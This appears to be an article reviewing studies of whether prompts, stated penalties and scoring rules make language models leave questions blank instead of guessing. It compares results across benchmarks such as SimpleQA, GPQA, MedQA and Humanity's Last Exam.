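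Threats and tips had no meaningful effect overall. Of 80 comparisons with the normal prompt, 15 were statistically significant, and 14 of those came from two Gemini models. The largest improvement was close to 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions, after a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. But on individual questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which would happen, so a better answer to a single question after a threat is very weak evidence that threats help.

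None of these prompts gave the model the option of leaving a blank, and Meincke and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention, so their results don't show whether a threat makes a model more likely to say "I don't know". The results make it less likely that an alarmed prompt helps a model find the right answer. Consistent with this, the share of correct answers on the questions with images fell in five of the six comparisons. If an alarmed prompt reduces errors, it probably does so by producing more blanks.

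Dramatic wording can also distract a model from the question. One of the Wharton prompts was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Accuracy on the engineering questions dropped sharply for both Gemini models because they often replied to the email instead of answering the question.

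## Experiments that state a penalty for wrong answers

A stated scoring rule implies how sure a model must be before it answers, which a threat of prison does not. Because the penalty is a number, researchers can raise it in steps, keep the rest of the prompt the same and count the blanks. At least four research groups have tried this. Two found that models hardly responded to the penalty, and the other two found that some models did respond.

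### Penalties that barely changed abstention

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a test they call RiskEval. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields). Those from Humanity's Last Exam were the hardest.

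The prompt described the model as "a careful expert test-taker". Under the scoring it stated, a correct answer earned 1 point, the word ABSTAIN earned 0 and an error lost L points. It then asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Only the penalty L changed between runs, with a maximum of 100. The prompt did not state the confidence threshold, so a model had to work it out in order to use it.

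The models kept answering almost all the questions, whatever the penalty. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 91% at a penalty of 10, or above 99% at a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, average stated confidence at penalties of 10 and above ranged from 51% for GPT-5-nano to 94% for Qwen3-Next-Thinking. Based on their own stated confidence, most of the models should have left most of these questions blank.

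Raising the penalty didn't lower the models' stated confidence, nor should it have, since the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on the penalty. But the models didn't use that confidence when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the one the formula gives for the model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, the two matched in 12% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 19% for GPT-5-nano and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's rate was higher because its stated confidence was usually so high that the formula favored answering, not because it was cautious, and its answers were usually wrong.

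A second version of the prompt told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to write ABSTAIN if they weren't "confident enough". This version is close to Ahmed's recipe, which also uses points and allows blanks, and it made almost no difference.

Two features of the experiment may have made the models look less responsive than they are. Both prompts asked for the model's "best answer", which discourages abstaining. For two of the three question sets, the researchers also used only 128 questions at each penalty, so a shift of a few percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. But under the formula, the shift should have been far larger.

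*Honesty over Accuracy* reports similar results for 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, plus a control without a penalty, allowed the models to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much between penalties of 1 and 100. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were among the least responsive, and in some cases accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

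The researchers conclude that a prompt can't override training that has rewarded any answer over none, and they then train models with real penalties. Their conclusion fits their own results and those of RiskEval, but it is too strong in general, because other models have changed their answers when told the rule.

### Where the rule changed the answers

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. They asked each question first with no mention of scoring, then with a rule that gave a blank 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. The table shows how the models responded without the rule, and how they scored at a penalty of 1 with and without it. The shares of wrong answers and blanks are calculated from the published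 scores, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

| Model | Right, no rule | Wrong, no rule | Blank, no rule | Score at penalty 1, no rule | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

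All four scores rose. Grok 4's gain of 0.20 means that the errors it avoided outnumbered the correct answers it lost by 20 per 100 questions. Each model already had a positive score without the rule, so skipping questions at random would have lowered its score toward zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5, at least, must therefore have chosen which questions to skip with some success. Gemini's gain of 0.03 is small enough to treat with caution.

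With one exception, the models also abstained more each time the stated threshold went up, but they still answered far too often. At a penalty of 3, a model scores below zero if more than 25% of its answers are wrong, and at a penalty of 9, if more than 10% are. All four models exceeded both limits, so each would have done better to leave every question blank. This is discouraging for anyone who takes the points in Ahmed's prompt literally, since his penalty is also 3, although recalling obscure facts is a different task from reading a contract.

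A model can respond strongly to the rule and still score below zero. Without the rule, GPT-5's answers would score about −0.83 at a penalty of 3, so it could improve a great deal and still score worse than if it left every answer blank. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence. Overconfidence is probably part of the explanation, but they didn't ask the models for their confidence in this experiment. A model that estimated its confidence accurately but didn't use the estimate to decide when to answer could score just as badly.

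The second model may have been GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. A copy of the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5 and gives the same total cost as the paper, $2,778.56.

The rule can also lead a model to leave fewer questions blank. In the same study, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions blank when it received only the question, but 1.5% when the prompt said there was no penalty for errors. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

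These figures give a rough estimate of how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to leave blank. If the second run shows how it would have answered the questions it left blank in the first, it left blank 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 73% of those it would have got right. That gives a targeting score of about 0.46, with no instruction to abstain. Zong and colleagues report a score of 0.345 for the same model on PopQA when it was told to say "I don't know", though with different questions and settings. GPT-5-mini evidently tended to leave questions blank without being told to, and one sentence in the prompt was enough to stop it.

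Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed, leaving a blank if they didn't. When the prompts didn't mention scoring, this check produced scores at a penalty of 1 of 0.52 for Gemini, 0.28 for GPT-5, 0.21 for Grok and 0.14 for Claude. These are clearly better than the scores from stating the rule for Gemini and GPT-5, and about the same for Grok and Claude. Combining the check with the stated rule worked best, with scores of 0.55, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.17, but the check requires three calls to the model for each question.

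### A rule under which answering can't pay

The experiments described so far all depend on how confident a model is, which nobody can observe directly. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, avoids this difficulty with one of its scoring rules, which gives nothing for a correct answer and takes away 1 point for a wrong one. A model can't gain by answering under this rule, however confident it is.

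The prompt presented a GPQA question with four options, listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible. The model had to reason before choosing an option or writing N to refuse. A refusal always scored 0. The table shows how often three models from 2024 refused under six scoring rules.

| Points for right / wrong | Best policy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
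|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | refuse everything | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 / −8 | answer if at least 89% sure | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 / −4 | answer if at least 80% sure | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 / −1 | answer everything | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 / −1 | answer everything | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 / 0 | answer everything | 1% | 2% | 2% |

In the last three rows, the best policy is to answer every question, because a random choice among four options has a positive expected score or, in the last row, can't lose points. The models came close to this, with a few needless refusals. In the first row, they were far from the best policy. GPT-4o answered 93% of the questions even though answering could only lose points. Misjudging its own uncertainty can't explain this, since no level of confidence would have justified answering.

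Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals rose steadily from 2% to 42% as the rules became harsher, but even 42% is less than half the rate the first rule calls for.

### Arithmetic that models can do but seldom use

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested whether the models could work out the expected score, using a prompt that kept the points but had no scientific content. The prompt described four identical boxes, one of which held a prize, and let the model open a box or decline. To measure a refusal rate, the paper used 100 paraphrases of this prompt, for example with doors instead of boxes.

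The same three models now behaved almost perfectly, declining 93% to 100% of the time under the three harshest rules and at most 8% of the time under the three most generous. GPT-4o had declined 7% of science questions when a right answer earned nothing, but it declined 99% of the time when the same rule applied to boxes.

The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning. Of 100 responses about boxes, 95 contained an expected-score calculation. Of 100 responses to the science questions, only 4 did, and all 4 calculations were correct. In the other 96, the model judged the risk informally. In one of these, it put its confidence at 95% and faced a penalty of 8, but decided that the possible loss outweighed the gain. The expected score for answering was 0.95 − (0.05 × 8), or 0.55, so it should have answered.

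The boxes are also an easier test because the prompt states the probability of success, one in four, whereas a model facing a science question has to estimate its own. That may explain some of the improvement. But the rule that offers nothing for a right answer requires no estimate, and the models still failed to apply it to science questions. They seem to have concentrated on solving the question and given little thought to whether they should answer it.

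### Leaving the decision to code or to a separate call

If a model reports its confidence but doesn't act on it, a program can act on it instead. Wang and colleagues took the answers and confidence figures from RiskEval and applied the threshold in code, replacing every answer whose confidence was below it with a blank. They divided the scores by 1 plus the penalty to make different penalties comparable. A blank is always worth 0. At a penalty of 10, a correct answer is worth 0.09 and an error −0.91. At a penalty of 100, the values are 0.01 and −0.99.

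The table gives the results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
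| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The code improved the score of every model, including the four not shown, and removed almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss. Errors are penalized so heavily on this scale that a model's score is close to the negative of the share of all questions it answered wrongly. GPT-5-nano therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 70% of the questions when it made its own decisions, and to almost none when the code made them.

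No model scored above zero, the score for leaving everything blank. GPT-5-nano came closest because its stated confidence seldom exceeded 91%, so the code blanked nearly all its answers. Leaving nearly everything blank is sensible when a model is almost always wrong and errors are heavily penalized, but it isn't evidence that the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

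The method fails for Gemini 2.5 Flash because a program that relies on the model's stated confidence can't correct for errors in it. That confidence was off by an average of 73 percentage points, and many of the model's wrong answers had stated confidence high enough to pass the threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that models often have accurate estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them. That claim is generous for Humanity's Last Exam, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 47 percentage points for all ten models.

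The argument is more convincing on GPQA, where the gap was about 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 9 for GPT-5-nano. The code raised GPT-5-nano's average score there across all penalties from 0.156 to 0.264, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386. All ten models gained. Once the model has reported a confidence, running the code takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave this step to the model if a program processes the output anyway.

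*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tests a method between the two, in which the model still decides whether to submit its answer, but in a separate call. The model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention points. In a second call, it states its confidence in that answer. In a third, it receives the answer, the confidence and the scoring rule, and is asked only whether to submit. For comparison, the researchers also tried a single prompt with all three steps, a prompt that only stated the rule, and one with no rule and no option to refuse.

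The experiments covered all four methods on six models and added MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The table shows the average score per question at a penalty of 8.

| Question set | No rule | Rule stated | Three steps in one prompt | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |

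Stating the rule gave a small but consistent improvement, raising the score in 34 of 36 comparisons with the prompt that omitted it. These comparisons include a second set of runs with a penalty of 4. Listing the steps in one prompt was no better overall than just stating the rule. Separate calls gave the highest score in 35 of the 36 cases.

Some of this gain also comes from leaving more questions blank. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 with the rule stated to −0.05 with separate calls, probably because it refused nearly every question. Its MedQA result is better evidence that it chose well which questions to refuse. It scored 0.15 when it had to answer every question and would have scored 0 by refusing them all, so refusing at random would have put it between the two. With separate calls it scored 0.48, so it must have been refusing mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

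The six models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. However, separate calls still improved the GPQA scores of two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Making three calls for every question adds cost and delay.

### Why the results disagree

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Questions | How the prompt stated the rule | Response to a harsher rule |
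|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | expert questions, science, school mathematics | points lost for an error | almost none |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | medicine, science, school mathematics | points lost for an error | almost none |
| Kalai and colleagues | factual recall | credit for a blank | more blanks in nearly every case |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | multiple-choice science | points lost for an error | more refusals, mostly by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

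High accuracy explains some of the flat results. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right and can't tell which ones it will get wrong. If it answers everything, it averages 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5, so abstaining wouldn't raise its score. At a penalty of 25 it averages −1.6, and at 100 it averages −9.1. The models in *Honesty over Accuracy* left almost no blanks, which is reasonable for a model this accurate at the two lower penalties but not at the two higher ones. High accuracy can't explain the results on Humanity's Last Exam, because every model there answered more than half of the questions wrong.

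The kind of question probably matters more. When a model tries to recall an obscure date, it may have a usable signal that it doesn't know the answer. That signal may be weaker on a mathematics problem, where reasoning usually produces an answer even when a step is wrong, or on a multiple-choice question, which supplies plausible answers. GPT-5-mini's behavior fits this account. It left 63% of SimpleQA blank without being asked to, but on Humanity's Last Exam it answered more than half of the questions wrongly even at penalties of 10 and above. However, the prompts also differed between the two tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals on GPQA show that a model can still decline to answer multiple-choice questions.

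Whether a prompt rewards blanks or penalizes errors seems to matter less. Kalai and colleagues ran a small comparison with penalties and found similar performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also responded to penalties.

Credit for blanks has the side effect of putting the threshold into the prompt, so the model has nothing to calculate. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold more explicitly in an example wording for a penalty of 1, which adds "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". RiskEval withheld the threshold. Its second prompt told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but didn't define "enough". Supplying the threshold could plausibly help, since the models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* almost never did the calculation while answering science questions. None of the four experiments tests this by giving the same model the same questions with and without the threshold,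 but adding it to a prompt takes only a few words.

The models also differed between studies. Kalai and colleagues chose the leading models of four companies, while RiskEval relied heavily on smaller and cheaper ones. Model size or quality can't fully explain the different results, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the least responsive models in *Honesty over Accuracy*. The wording and the questions can't fully explain them either. With identical prompts and questions, the harshest rule raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 2% to 42%, but GPT-4o's only from 1% to 7%.

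## Tests in which no correct answer is available

Most of the experiments so far test whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In others, researchers make every available answer wrong by deleting the right option from a multiple-choice question or removing a fact that a problem needs, then count how often the model answers anyway.

When none of the listed options is correct, a model has to compare its own answer with the options to recognize that it should abstain, which is a different skill from judging how sure it is of that answer. Suppose a question asks for 17 × 6 and offers 96, 104 and 112. A model that is certain the answer is 102 should leave the question blank. The scoring formula still applies in principle, since the chance that any listed option is right is close to zero. But an instruction to leave a blank "if unsure" may not cover this case at all, because the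 model is sure of its answer.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a similar separation in small models, whose ordinary confidence indicated whether an answer was right but not whether the question could be answered. On questions with a false assumption, measures based on the models' output scored 0.50 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance.

### Losing the answer to a question the model can solve

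The test closest to Ahmed's prompt combines a deleted option with announced points. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (multiple-choice question answering), Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,237 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the correct option from each question. Some questions could still be answered. One asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and with 1:4 deleted, the list still included 15:60. The researchers excluded 119 questions that had a faulty answer key or a second defensible option, which left 1,118.

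Each model first answered the original questions three times, with no option to abstain. Kim and Jung counted a question as reliably solved if the model got it right every time. The model then received those questions again with the correct option removed. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN, and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option.

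| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Questions reliably solved | Wrong choices on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 1,080 | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 1,051 | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 1,025 | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 1,046 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 1,068 | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 1,004 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 1,032 | 27.6% |
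| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 726 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 847 | 8.6% |

Ignorance can't easily explain these errors, because the models had solved the same questions three times. Accuracy also doesn't predict the error rate very well. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but chose a wrong option nearly twice as often. The comparison is rough, since each model has its own set of solved questions and the two ran at different reasoning settings.

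Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate in the table, but only 76.9% of its responses to the altered questions were usable. The rates exclude the rest, most of which were incomplete. Across all 1,118 questions, Qwen chose a wrong option in about 8% of its responses, abstained in 68% and gave nothing usable in 23%. If every unusable response had ended in a wrong choice, its rate would be about 32%, so its apparent lead over GPT-5 may not be real.

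Flawed questions may also explain some of the remaining errors. The exclusions lowered GPT-5's rate on reliably solved questions from 13.5% to 10.2%, and the researchers acknowledge that some ambiguous questions may remain.

But other errors are unmistakable. GPT-5-mini correctly calculated the sum of an infinite series as about 1.58198. It chose 1.581 when that was an option. When it wasn't, the model wrote that 1.618 was the closest choice and chose that. On a problem about graphs, it found the right answer, 3, and noted that this wasn't among the choices. It then concluded that the question must have been about a better-known problem whose answer is 6. In both cases the model had enough information to abstain, but it treated the list as evidence that one of the options had to be right.

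When no correct option is available, models may choose a wrong one more often outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, and Qwen3-8B on 32.7%. These questions also had fewer options, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Saying that every option may be wrong

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Kim and Jung compared three instructions while keeping the points the same. The first said only that the model could abstain and should maximize its expected score, the second told it to abstain if unsure, and the third, which produced the results above, told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The figures are for wrong choices on reliably solved questions.

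| Model | Points only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling models to abstain if unsure helped three of them, mostly by a few points, while the other three did no better or got worse. That makes sense if the models were confident in their reasoning. Prompts that named the specific problem helped all six models and cut Gemini-3.0-Flash's wrong choices by more than two-thirds. This is another reason for a prompt to state when a model should leave a blank.

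Kim and Jung didn't offer ABSTAIN when the right option was still on the list, so they couldn't measure how many right answers this instruction might suppress.

Some models also did better when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. When the models had to give only the answer, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's wrong choices rose from 13.6% to 69.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 27.6% to 58.4%. Both models also became much less accurate on the original questions. GPT-5-mini hardly changed, probably because it reasons before it writes its reply.

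### Why the penalty result is weak evidence

Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. Kim and Jung tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points with the "none is correct" instruction in place. Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong answer 10.2%, 9.1% and 9.9% of the time, respectively, and no model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points.

It would be easy to read this as further proof that models ignore penalties, but these penalties were small next to the 4 points for a correct answer. The general formula for the confidence threshold gives:

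| Correct | Wrong | Calculation | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −0.5 | 0.5/4.5 | 11% |
| +4 | −1 | 1/5 | 20% |
| +4 | −2 | 2/6 | 33% |

Under all three rules, a model should abstain if it trusted its result of 1.58198 and saw that no option matched, and should answer if it gave one of the options an even chance of being right. The mildest and harshest rules called for different behavior only if the model put its best option's chance of being right between 11% and 33%, which may have been rare. The penalty would have had to be 12 points to reach the 75% threshold in Ahmed's prompt. The flat results that Wang and colleagues got with penalties of up to 100 are much stronger evidence.

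### Medical questions without their right option

In May 2026, a Stanford team published a similar test with medical exam questions. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a set drawn from African medical schools. They deleted the right option from half of each set. (The newsletter article *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026) wrongly has all 500 MedQA questions losing theirs.)

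The basic prompt already contained much of Ahmed's recipe. It let the model leave the choice blank and give a code for the reason, and asked for a confidence figure and a short rationale. The safety prompt added that the model must abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgment was always safer than guessing. The table shows how often the models chose an option when the correct one was missing, first with the basic prompt and then with the safety prompt.

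| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% |

On average, the safety prompt cut these choices from about 70% to 48%. Unlike Kim and Jung, Handler and colleagues also measured accuracy on the questions that kept their correct option. It fell by an average of only 1 percentage point for four of the models. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more correct answers on the unaltered ones. For the other four models, the instruction was worth using, even though they still answered close to half or more of the altered questions.

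The 70% figure probably overstates the problem. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and when that option is removed, the second-best may be a reasonable answer. Handler and colleagues describe no screening for such options, and they didn't limit the count to questions each model could solve. They tested both prompts on the same questions, so this is less of a concern when comparing the prompts.

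The team also tested open-ended health questions that lacked information about the patient. On 181 questions that needed more context but gave no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for it 73% to 96% of the time. On 180 questions that might have been urgent, they failed to advise seeking care appropriately only 5% to 36% of the time. A different safety prompt, which asked models to express uncertainty when they lacked information, lowered the overall rate of inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong choices on the multiple-choice questions but the second-highest rate of inappropriate answers on the open-ended ones, so doing well on one format did not mean doing well on the other.

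### Many blanks, little detection

A model that abstains on most questions will do well on any test where every answer is wrong. To find out whether it detects that the correct option is missing, researchers need to compare how often it abstains on such a test with how often it abstains when the correct option is present.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, made this comparison with 194 questions based on Arctic research. Each had four possible answers plus "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The table covers five of the eight models. Its first column of figures is estimated from the published scores.

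| Model | Right, when possible | Blank, right option present | Blank, right option absent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |

Deleting the right answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 points across all eight models. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra left 74% of the questions without a right answer blank, but it also left 63% of the others blank, so the 74% alone overstates how well it detected that the right answer was missing.

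The difficulty of the questions only partly explains the small differences. Many were too hard for the models, and a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect its removal. But ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer to 58% of the questions when it was available, far more than the 25% expected from guessing, and still almost never abstained when it was missing. Astra is an even clearer case. It answered 37% of the questions when the right option was present, and roughly nine in ten of those answers were right, but it still answered 26% of the questions when that option was removed.

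Language models wrote and checked the test's questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them. Wilcox and colleagues also used only one prompt, so they can't say whether a line such as "none of these may be correct" would have helped.

### Questions with missing facts or false assumptions

Questions without a list of options can also be unanswerable. *AbstentionBench*, from June 2025, has over 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, a dog owner knows the dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted all the background and left only the final sentence.

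Models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1 did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, such as future events, but almost never abstained on a medical set with the patient's details removed. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) had found that larger models were better at rejecting both options when both were wrong, so size may help with some kinds of unanswerable question but not others.

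On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when a model should abstain raised abstention both in ordinary models and in those trained to reason at length, which abstained less without the prompt. It did not cause many more needless abstentions. This fits Kim and Jung's finding that naming the problem helps. The measurements are somewhat imprecise, because a small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The judge was also told whether the question called for abstention, which could have biased its verdicts.

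A much smaller test suggests that a vague appeal to honesty is less dependable. For its *2026 LLM Hallucination Benchmark Research Note* (2026), JurisTech, a vendor that advises banks and lenders, gave eight models 15 general-knowledge questions followed by 30 science and finance questions with no correct option. One of these 30 asked for the return on equity of a food stall without giving the owner's share. The prompt opened with either "Answer questions:" or a request to answer "truthfully and honestly".

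With the second version, three models improved, two got worse and three stayed the same. GPT-5.4 rose from "Fair" to "Very Good", while GPT-5.5 fell from "Very Good" to "Good". Other language models assigned these ratings, and JurisTech gives no counts of right and wrong responses, so a change of one grade could easily be chance. The unanswerable questions were also grouped into two blocks. Grok 4.20 dismissed both blocks without assessing the questions individually, and was still rated "Good".

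### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Later research on why models answer unanswerable questions often finds that they had detected the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used models' written reasoning to compare how often they recognized missing information with how often they abstained. After training on problems with missing facts, a Qwen model recognized the omission in 77.8% of such problems but abstained on only 63.6%, so it answered at least 14% of them despite recognizing that information was missing.

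To fix this, they trained the model further to declare a question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was unanswerable. The model then abstained almost every time it detected a gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses training rewards, and grades the results with a lightly edited version of AbstentionBench's judging prompt.

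Prompting a model to check a question's assumptions before answering may lead it to find problems that aren't there. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* describes a pilot by Wagner in which Llama-3.1-8B, given such a prompt, objected to 74% of false assumptions but also to 57% of questions with nothing wrong with them. The pilot tested only this one small model, and a stronger one might be better at telling the two apart.

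*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a task that resembles searching a contract for a clause. If a name isn't on a complete list of employees, the person isn't an employee, but if the list is partial, we can't tell. By default, the three models tested too often concluded "no" from incomplete evidence. Allowing them to abstain reduced that error but made them answer "unknown" more often when the evidence did settle the question. Explicit rules for the task improved overall accuracy in all three.

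## Requiring a reason for each blank

A model that detects missing or conflicting information could report the problem as well as leave a blank. Ahmed instructs his model to explain each blank in one sentence. He argues that the sentence shows the reader what to check, and that having to write it makes the model look for evidence before deciding. He also reports that the values the model did give became more accurate, although he attributes this mainly to the permission to leave blanks.

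Each claim needs its own test. To test whether reasons help readers, researchers could give reviewers the same blanks with and without reasons, then compare how long the reviewers take and how many fields they resolve correctly.

A test of whether requiring a reason changes the model's decisions needs two prompts that differ only in that requirement. If the requirement makes the model check its answers more carefully, a larger share of its blanks should replace errors rather than correct answers, which would raise the targeting score. The position of the reason also matters because a model writes its output in order. A reason that comes after a blank can't have influenced it, unless the model worked through the question before writing either.

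Comparing the same two prompts could show whether the remaining answers improve. The comparison should cover only the fields the model filled in under both prompts, so that extra blanks can't account for any improvement.

No published study appears to vary only the demand for a reason. The alarmed prompt that Madhusudhan and colleagues tested asked for one, but it also threatened the user with prison. The 2025 study *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* tested whether "thinking" prompts help models abstain when they answer questions about a robot's surroundings. The smallest model improved slightly, and the larger ones got worse. Reasoning at length differs from giving a one-sentence reason, but the result suggests we shouldn't assume that more explanation leads to better decisions.

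### Abstaining without explaining why

The nearest evidence comes from *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which scored abstentions and explanations separately on about 2,900 questions, some of which have no reliable answer. One problem defines x through an equation and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. A model that writes "I don't know" has abstained correctly, but it gets credit for its explanation only if it points out that y is undefined. Another model, o4-mini, compared each explanation with a reference and agreed with human raters on 86% of a sample of 100.

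The default prompt already told models to follow "I don't know" with a request for the missing information or an explanation. A second version added five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. The table's last column gives the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and gave the right reason.

| Model | Prompt | Answerable: correct | Answerable: blank | Unanswerable: blank | Unanswerable: blank with right reason |
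|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | default | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | with examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | default | 62.4% | 12.7% | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with examples | 58.8% | 12.5% | 45.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | default | 71.9% | 11.5% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | with examples | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

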